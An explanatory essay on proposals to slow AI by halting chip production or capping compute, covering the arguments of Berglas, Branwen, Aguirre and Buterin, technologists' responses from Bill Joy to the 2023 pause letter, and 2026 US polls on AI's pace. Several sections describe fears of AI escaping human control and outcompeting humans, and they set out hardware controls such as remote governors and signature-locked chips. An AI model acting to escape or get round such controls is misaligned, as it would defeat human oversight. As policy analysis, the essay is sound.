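# Halting Computing Hardware to Slow AI: Public Opinion and the Opposition of Technologists

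## What a hardware halt would mean, and who has proposed one

A hardware halt would stop the production of new computer chips, or of more powerful ones. Its proponents fear that artificial intelligence will outgrow human control, and they see chips as the ingredient of AI that governments could most easily withhold. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed the idea in 2008. Other writers have since developed versions of it, along with several milder limits on how much computation AI developers may use. These limits would leave chip factories running, so a person can support one of them and still oppose a halt.

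### Why AI depends on hardware

Almost every prominent AI system today is a neural network, which uses billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A computer, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network, scores the results, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train a system or to run it afterwards.

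Training AI models with more compute, power and data has consistently improved their performance, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 models. The group's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Better algorithms also account for part of the progress, but training a frontier model still requires tens of thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, with very fast connections between them.

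Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few other companies design accelerators, and most of them send their designs to another company's fab, a factory that makes chips. There, machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, a process called lithography. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that, for AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. The finished chips go into servers, which are kept in data centers, large buildings that supply them with large amounts of electricity and cooling.

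Fabs have become fewer as they have become more expensive. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects figures on the cost of keeping up with Moore's law, the trend of chips holding about twice as many transistors every two years. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007. TSMC spent more than $9 billion on one around 2012, and a fab for its 2028 generation of chips will cost more than $32 billion. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometer features, an old standard, but by 2012 only five could make them with features of 20 to 22 nanometers.

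### Why hardware looks like the place for a limit

People who favor different hardware limits reason in much the same way, starting from how easily software spreads. Once somebody has found a better training method or published a set of weights, anyone can copy it across any border, and no inspector can be sure of finding every copy. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, expected that once the field came close to human-level AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step.

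Unlike software, which can be copied, every chip has to be manufactured. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, and their plants are too large to hide. A government can therefore check whether anyone is breaking a limit by monitoring the plants, the machines that go into them and the chips that come out, without reading anyone's code. This is the argument for limiting AI through hardware, and it explains why the same few companies appear in nearly every proposal.

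Branwen examined the claim that fabs are hard to hide in the most detail. To build Fab 42, Intel moved 875,000 cubic yards of earth and used the world's largest land-based crane, which arrived in about 250 truckloads. One fab draws 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Illegal drug laboratories escape the police because they are small and use simple, century-old chemistry, neither of which is true of a modern fab. Counterfeit electronics, however, mostly come from legitimate factories running undeclared shifts, so inspectors would have to count what licensed fabs produce as well as search for secret ones.

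Branwen argues that regulation would work even if it pushed the industry toward many small fabs. The industry concentrated because large plants make chips far more cheaply, so scattering production would raise prices and slow progress, which is the regulator's goal.

The essay also gives evidence that small shocks to production have large effects. In December 2010 the power at a Toshiba memory plant failed for about 0.07 seconds. The plant took two days to return to full operation, and world output of that type of memory fell by 7.5% for the quarter. In 1993 an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant cut off 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages, and within about four weeks the spot price of computer memory more than doubled. Both cases involved memory, whereas a halt would target AI processors, and both were accidents that everyone involved was trying to repair. They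 are good evidence that production is concentrated, but much weaker evidence about whether governments could hold output down for years against companies and countries that wanted it back.

Several of these writers compare chips with nuclear fuel. Berglas argued that anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can fairly easily make a crude atomic bomb, and that the difficulty of making the fuel "is why we are alive today." Branwen adds that most observers in the 1940s thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, yet only eight countries had them almost seventy years after Hiroshima. Aguirre considers chips easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into chips.

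### Where each proposal acts

Four kinds of proposal would act at different points between the chip factory and the finished AI system. In public debate, people often use words like "pause" and "moratorium" for all four, although they would stop quite different things.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware halt | Production of new chips, or of chips above a set power | Use of all existing chips, including for training AI | Governments of countries with fabs or makers of chip machinery, through production bans and export controls |
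| Data center moratorium | Building or expanding data centers in one territory | Chip production, existing data centers, building elsewhere | Local, state or national authorities that grant permits |
| Compute cap | Training or running any one AI system above a set amount of compute | Chip production, data centers, all smaller systems | National regulators, with help from chipmakers and perhaps an international agency |
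| Training pause | Training AI systems above some level of capability | Chip production, construction, use of existing systems | Developers themselves, or governments if developers refuse |

The best-known call for a training pause is an open letter from March 2023. Its more than 1,100 signatories called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, as Slashdot reported in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*. Data center moratoriums have mostly been local, though Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national one.

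A hardware halt would also work more slowly than a training pause, which takes effect on the day developers obey it. Existing chips would stay in use, and the effect of the halt would build up as the world missed out on new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, and ignoring chips that wear out, then a year after a complete halt the world would have 40% of the AI compute it would have had without one. That share would fall to 16% after two years and about 10% after two and a half.

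The largest developers might feel the halt later than that. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves others, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. During a halt, they could keep growing for a while by buying or renting compute from other users. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production, so a halt that began then would limit them sooner.

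### Proposals to stop production

Berglas made the most sweeping proposal, which was for governments to outlaw the production of faster computers and so "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power." It appeared in the first version of the paper in 2008 and was still in a draft of January 2012. Berglas argued from evolution that, among many artificial intelligences, those best at acquiring resources and surviving would prevail, and they would have no use for humans. Berglas therefore dismissed the hope of designing a friendly AI as wishful thinking, but thought a limit on hardware would give researchers more time to try.

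Berglas also worried, based on an admittedly crude estimate, that the dangerous hardware might already exist. Ordinary desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and Berglas guessed that the parts of the brain that understand speech take up well over 0.01% of its volume. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would then match the whole brain, and supercomputers or networks of hijacked PCs could reach that speed. So a ban on faster chips might not be enough. Ideally, Berglas wrote, governments would also make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. A 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, would still run nearly all useful applications except games with elaborate graphics. Berglas thought such measures might delay catastrophe by decades or centuries, but later stopped believing they could work.

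Branwen considered the same target, but was concerned with which kind of AI would come first. Around 2012, when Branwen was writing, many people who thought about advanced AI expected it to be either a detailed simulation of a human brain or a program written from scratch. Simulation seemed to need enormous computing power, with estimates from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, while a program written from scratch might need only a clever idea. Slower chips would therefore delay brain simulation in particular and make the other kind of AI more likely to arrive first. Neural networks have since turned out to need enormous computing power too, so the analysis of fabs is now relevant to AI in general.

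Branwen declined to argue whether anyone should slow chip progress. Such a policy would raise the price of processors, which would burden cheap devices and poor countries most, and "any delay in economic growth also kills." Justifying it would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here." Branwen assumed that somebody else had made the case and asked whether the policy could succeed. He concluded that only a state or a coalition of states could carry it out. He was close to certain that no state would ever attack fabs to delay AI, since the United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear program when it had much stronger reasons to. That leaves regulation by agreement, which Branwen thought China was unlikely to accept.

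The most recent of these proposals is also the closest to a hardware halt aimed at current AI. In February 2026, Itay Knaan Harpaz, the chief technology officer of two software companies, called for a full stop to producing and selling new AI accelerators for the data center clusters that train AI. Governments would enforce the ban through export controls on the most advanced lithography machines and agreements with the companies that run chip factories. The ban would not cover phones, laptops or existing data centers.

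The argument starts from open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Knaan Harpaz cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by three to fifteen months. However careful the leading laboratories are, somebody else will soon have a comparable system and can remove its safety training. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same result. Rules for the leading laboratories therefore provide only a short delay, and a shortage of chips is the only thing that would also hold back everyone else.

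Knaan Harpaz puts the cost of a halt in the trillions of dollars and expects a recession, since weather forecasting, medical imaging and much other work use the same chips. Harpaz argues for acting quickly because the cost of stopping rises as the economy comes to depend on AI spending. Harpaz only sketches a plan for ending the halt, in which production would resume in controlled steps once there are good grounds for thinking it safe, and admits to being much surer of the need to stop than of the conditions for starting again.

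### Proposals that leave the fabs open

Knaan Harpaz chose to target chip factories, or fabs, partly out of doubt that anyone could verify a limit on how people use chips, since data centers are easier to hide. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks such a limit could be verified by having the chips report how they are used.

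In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes two caps. The first would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP. The second would limit the speed of any system to 10^20 FLOP per second, which Aguirre roughly equates to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The first cap covers more than a single training run. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the computation that went into the large model also counts toward the small one, so developers can't use this method to get around the cap.

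When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, its cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a system. The largest run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, half the cap. On the recent trend, compute doubles about every five months, so the cap would soon constrain the largest developers, if undisclosed runs have not already passed it. Aguirre intends the cap to be adjustable and expects that it may have to be lowered as better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

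To enforce the cap, the United States government would first ask companies to stop any training run above it. It would also warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would have to add controls to their products. A large cluster would then need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, and would stop when the permission ran out. Other controls could limit which chips may connect to one another, or confirm that a chip is nearby by timing its reply to a message, since no signal travels faster than light. Later, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would deny high-end hardware to countries that stayed out. Aguirre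 thinks updates to existing chips could add many of these controls, though a robust version would need new designs.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, also proposes using permission signals, but for an emergency brake that would stay unused most of the time. In his January 2025 post *d/acc*, he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and warned that slowing progress cannot work forever. He proposed the brake in response to critics who thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before those defenses were ready.

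Even then, Buterin would begin with legal liability, making the users, sellers and developers of AI pay for the harm it does, and would turn to hardware only if convinced that liability was too weak. The aim would be the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, for instance after signs that a near-superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. New industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only after receiving a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every device, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's or company's hardware and spare another's, and a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. Consumer devices would not need the signatures.

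Used in full, this "soft pause" would be harsher than any hardware halt, because it would shut down most of the machines that run today's AI services as well as those that train new models. It would also take time to prepare, because Buterin describes putting the trusted chip in newly produced hardware, not in accelerators already in use. If sales follow Epoch AI's trend, and again ignoring chips that wear out, the older accelerators would still make up about 10% of the world's AI compute two and a half years after the rule began. A 90% cut would become possible only then, and a 99% cut after about five years. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He would use the extra time to build defenses against hacking, engineered diseases and mass manipulation.

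## How technologists received such proposals from 2000 to 2023

Most technologists who publicly responded to such proposals rejected them, including many who agreed that the technology was dangerous. The dispute began in 2000, before Berglas's paper, over a plan to abandon whole fields of research, and it came up in the White House press room in March 2023.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. He feared that the products of these technologies could copy themselves out of control, as an engineered plague would, or that superintelligent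 robots would compete with people for resources. He called for relinquishment, which means deliberately abandoning a line of technology because of its dangers, even if that meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's plan did not target factories. Markoff (2000) reported in the New York Times that Joy thought the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Scientists would therefore have to police themselves through strict codes of ethics. Joy cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, but doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development.

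Markoff observed that almost all computer industry technologists were more optimistic. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightens them. Danny Hillis, founder of a supercomputer company, called Joy "pretty unusual", since few technologists tried to look at the whole picture and most of those who did were optimists. Three weeks later, Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy* that Silicon Valley "is not impressed". The writer Virginia Postrel was harsher, calling Joy's essay a "childish manifesto" in *Joy, to the World*.

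Some critics called Joy a neo-Luddite, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. He rejected the label, but had made it easier to apply by finding some merit in the reasoning of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to the dangers, took them as seriously as Joy did but disagreed about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning a whole field would deprive sick people of treatments. He thought nanotechnology could hardly be abandoned anyway, since it was the end point of a push toward smaller parts throughout industry, and any company or country that stopped would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that the work would continue underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people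 would have the expertise.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous designs and let the rest of the field continue. Under one guideline, engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also described a design in which each machine would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, much as Aguirre and Buterin would later have AI chips wait for permission to run. As evidence that defenses can keep up, he cited computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He admitted that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected a deadlier threat to lead to a much stronger defense.

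Other replies rejected relinquishment at any scale. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether to stop research that might lead to intelligent machines. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he called it arrogant to think that human logic could foresee the effects of an invention. In excerpts published in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that people still cannot agree whether the car has been good for society, so they can hardly judge technologies that do not exist yet. By the same reasoning, no one can promise that those technologies will be safe. Dertouzos also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter, but the later success of neural networks has largely refuted this view. Kurzweil shared Dertouzos's conclusion but objected to his reasoning in their exchange of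 letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

The philosopher Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called the policy unworkable and "ethically appalling", and predicted that it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail.

The reply to Bill Joy by John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid is friendlier to limits than it first appears. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, called Joy "no luddite" but accused him of tunnel vision for overlooking the courts, protesters, regulators and customers who slow a fast-moving technology down. In a longer version, Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of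 the century, but only around 100 were in place by then. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and regulation forced companies to retreat.

Brown and Duguid meant these cases to calm people who feared runaway technology, but they are also evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Their assessment of AI has proved much less accurate. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or language skills of a five-year-old, and they saw robots as no great threat to society.

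### Berglas, Branwen and their readers

James Hughes, a sociologist who writes about new technologies, argued that a country that outlaws a technology only drives it abroad, an objection that later proposals also met. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report his argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ideas for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Hughes also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent, because countries could give up the weapons and keep peaceful research such as vaccine development, while AGI research has no such clear line between safe and dangerous work. He favored regulation by state agencies and cooperation between countries.

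The survey, which first circulated in 2013, covers the hardware proposals of Berglas and Branwen in a short passage on relinquishment. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment, and they rejected it too. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that people ever would. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered precedents, including China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that Western countries could abandon the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because reasonable substitutes existed, which is probably not true of AGI.

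They concluded that such proposals, including hardware limits as well as outright bans, were not viable. The lack of a permanent precedent is a weaker objection to a plan like Branwen's, which aimed only at delay. A footnote reports, without giving reasons, that Berglas had by then told them privately that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

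Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulating AI research, but warned that regulation might fail if developers obeyed only the letter of the law and privately thought the fears overblown. They wrote that convincing governments might not be enough without also convincing the much larger group of people who develop AI.

Branwen's essay met resistance even from people who took AI risk seriously. Branwen posted it as gwern in March 2012 on LessWrong, a forum where many members worried about advanced AI, and it drew 89 comments. Some readers accepted that nobody could hide a modern fab, but most of the discussion was about other objections.

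The longest argument was about international politics. One commenter thought that any country that slowed its own chips would fall behind in trade and defense. Another objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that the treaty against their spread let the five existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, which gave them a selfish reason to enforce it, whereas an agreement on chips would require sacrifices from every country that signed. Branwen repeated the essay's point that nuclear weapons had spread far less than experts expected, and added that pushing chips beyond the state of the art was harder than copying an old bomb design.

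Other commenters disputed the economics. One argued that wrecking a fab would not deter new investors, because they look at future profits, not other people's losses. Another thought higher prices would not stop progress, because rich customers would pay ten times as much for chips. Branwen answered that a tenfold increase would be catastrophic for data centers, and that the most expensive Intel processor he could find in an online shop cost only $1,050. The commenter was closer to the truth on this point, since AI developers now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single accelerator.

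A third group worried that the world would miss out on advances such as better drugs and perhaps better defenses against asteroids. Branwen largely agreed, and had already conceded in the essay that slower growth would lead to deaths.

The strongest reactions came from readers who thought the essay endorsed terrorism, because an early version discussed attacks on fabs before saying that only governments could carry them out successfully. One member wrote that he would rather share the planet with uploaded minds than with people who bomb factories, and another left the forum. Branwen changed the title, stated near the top that terrorism would not work, and removed the text from LessWrong so that people would read the corrected version.

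*Slowing Moore's Law* drew only 17 comments when it appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in October 2013. One mocked the essay for basing thousands of words on a single sentence about why simulated brains would be dangerous. The commenter saw no danger that called for a plan, whereas the argument on LessWrong had mostly been about whether the plan could work.

### The pause letter of March 2023

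As late as December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace complained that even people who feared AI had given little thought to slowing it down. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on developers to pause training for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly.

Joy had been close to alone among prominent technologists, but well-known AI researchers supported this letter. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for work on neural networks, signed it, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies a pause would have affected most,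 did not.

Researchers who study the social harms of AI objected first. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who published a reply within days. They wrote that the letter dwelt on hypothetical minds and overlooked harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. Though they opposed the letter, they wanted more regulation, with laws that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

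Scientists with ties to industry made nearly the opposite complaint. Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, called the pause a terrible idea that would hold back useful work in education and health care. He saw no realistic way to stop every team without government force, and thought governments would set an awful precedent by halting technologies they did not understand. In a public discussion with Ng that April, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared Bengio's award, argued for regulating products but not research. He thought it was premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a design for it.

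A few critics accepted the general aim but thought the request was badly made. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Bill Gates did not see who could make every country stop, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said a pause would simply benefit China.

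The letter also raised suspicions about financial motives. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and newspapers reported in April 2023 that he had registered a new AI company two weeks before the letter appeared. Critics concluded that he wanted the leading laboratories to pause while he caught up. That October, Ng said of the wider debate that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. That theory does not fit the letter well, because the leading laboratories would have had to stop first and their heads had not signed. Musk did stand to gain from a pause, but that is little evidence about the motives of the thousands of academics who signed.

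### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his alternative. He argued that governments should shut down all large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used to train AI, and set a compute cap that would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted them to track every GPU sold and allow no exceptions for militaries. The article included no call to end chip production.

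The passage on enforcement drew more attention than the rest of Yudkowsky's proposal. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent extinction by AI.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. The question drew laughter, and Jean-Pierre responded by describing the administration's general plans for managing AI's risks. On social media many readers took the article as a call to bomb data centers, and some as a call for nuclear war. Yudkowsky answered that every law and treaty rests on the threat of force, that honest writers should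 admit this, and that he meant predictable action by states, never violence by individuals. In April LeCun publicly told Yudkowsky to stop and warned that such scaremongering could get people killed.

Branwen's readers had made the same complaint in 2012, but with less reason, because Branwen did not expect any state to attack a fab to delay AI. Yudkowsky did want governments to be ready to bomb a data center. Critics who objected to the risk of war understood his article correctly, but others misread it as encouraging vigilantes.

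The press remained divided about the fear behind the proposal. The philosopher Huw Price collected dismissive coverage from that summer, including a Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who compared the concern to religion (Price 2023). But in September TIME named Yudkowsky one of the hundred most influential people in AI.

### Old objections and new ones

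The objections to Joy had changed little by 2023. Ng cited health care in defending AI, much as Kurzweil had cited cancer patients, and Schmidt's remark about China was a newer version of Hughes's point about technology moving abroad. The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023) noted that people often framed AI as an unstoppable process, which is how Brown and Duguid had described the talk about technology in 2000. Many critics still accepted the danger but rejected the proposed remedy, as Kurzweil had. In May 2023, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not propose a pause or hardware limits.

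Sotala and Yampolskiy had already recorded the philosophers Alfred Nordmann and Daniel Dennett complaining that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present problems. In 2023 the same complaint came from researchers who could point to harm done by products already on sale, and who wanted the companies restrained for that reason. The suspicion of commercial motives was much newer. Joy had argued against his own industry's interests, and nobody stood to make money from Branwen's essay, but by 2023 a pause could decide which companies led a very valuable market. Aaronson's question about when to resume was also more pressing for the letter, which proposed only a pause, than it had been for Joy, who wanted to give up some technologies altogether. Opinion polls soon found the public much more willing to support a pause than its critics in the industry were.

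## What the public says about slowing or pausing AI

In six American polls from 2026, people who said AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who said its pace was about right by roughly two to one or more. Support for a pause in development varies more from poll to poll. In September 2026 it was 48% in one poll and 68% in another, probably because the pollsters asked the question so differently. Few pollsters have asked whether people would accept a pause with a specific downside, such as falling behind China, and none of these polls asked about stopping chip production.

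People who think AI is moving too fast may want only stricter safety rules, and people who like the idea of a pause may stop supporting it when they learn its downsides. News reports often treat these opinions as the same. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70% of them "think the technology should be slowed", which is a view about policy.

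### Whether AI is developing too fast

The AP-NORC poll has one of the stronger methods, because NORC recruits its panel at random instead of relying on volunteers. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of those adults, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

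Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, not its development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a large online survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, both report that some respondents were "not sure." YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in a poll for *The Economist* in early May, and asked Americans a similar question three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

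| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | a few percent |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 11 | 6,594 people online | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | Americans | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
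| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | Americans | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

The share of people answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in the three weeks between the two YouGov polls, apparently because of a small change in the question. The answers to the earlier poll add up to 100%, so it seems to have had no "not sure" option, while about 12% of people in the later poll fell outside the three main answers. Among those who chose one of the three, "too fast" rose slightly, to about 74%.

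Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans varies across polls. In YouGov's first poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held this view, compared with 71% and 66% in its second. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, the gap was 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. President Trump had by then dismissed calls for a slowdown, which may have changed some Republicans' minds, but the different pollster and question could also explain the wider gap.

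The evidence on age is less consistent. Fox News found in January that voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to think the use of AI was moving too fast. In YouGov's June poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But in AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of adults under 30 chose "too fast", compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Young people may have grown more worried over the year, but none of these pollsters asked the same question both early and late in the year.

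There is little polling evidence from before 2026. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a 2023 US survey, 30% of respondents thought the pace of AI was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain, which leaves about 49% who thought it was too fast. In 2026, Pew found that 63% thought it was too fast, with a similar share undecided. Concern about the pace has therefore probably grown, though some of the 14-point difference could come from the wording of the questions or how respondents were chosen.

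In a better-known 2023 poll, YouGov asked 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. The difference between that 72% and AP-NORC's 64% doesn't show that the public became less worried, because YouGov asked what people wanted to happen, while AP-NORC asked how they thought things were going.

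*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from 2023 onward as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Gallup polls (2026) show a less steady trend in opinion of AI in general. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

### What people fear from it

Some people who want AI to move more slowly do not share the fear of extinction that led Berglas and Yudkowsky to propose limits on hardware. In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll, conducted with the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos, in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. They were almost evenly split on its effect on their own lives, with 50% calling it good for them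 and 49% bad.

When the pollsters listed possible consequences of AI's growth, 33% of people saw a high risk of human extinction. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%).

Public First, a London firm, had surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico the month before, between September 13 and 15. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of that and 26% a moderate one. The first two groups add up to 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll.

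Perhaps a third of Americans take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as proponents of hardware limits want them to. That is a surprisingly large share for an idea that drew laughter in the White House press room three years earlier, but it is about half the share who think AI is moving too fast. The rest of that larger group may be worried about jobs or hacking, and laws that address those problems directly might satisfy them without limiting compute.

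### Support for a pause

Pollsters began asking about a pause soon after the open letter of March 2023. Roussel and colleagues found that about 60% of respondents supported the letter's six-month pause. Later pollsters mostly dropped the six-month limit and asked about a pause that would last until some condition was met.

The firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025. Its question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and asked about pausing development of AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 36.1% were strongly in favor, 30.6% somewhat in favor, 16.9% not sure, 11.3% somewhat opposed and 5.0% strongly opposed. In total, 67% favored a pause and 16% opposed it, and strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents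 by about seven to one.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% did not want anyone to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The 64% combines two groups with different views. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, a position that amounts to relinquishment. The other 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. This group favors something closer to a training pause, and might welcome superhuman AI once that condition was met.

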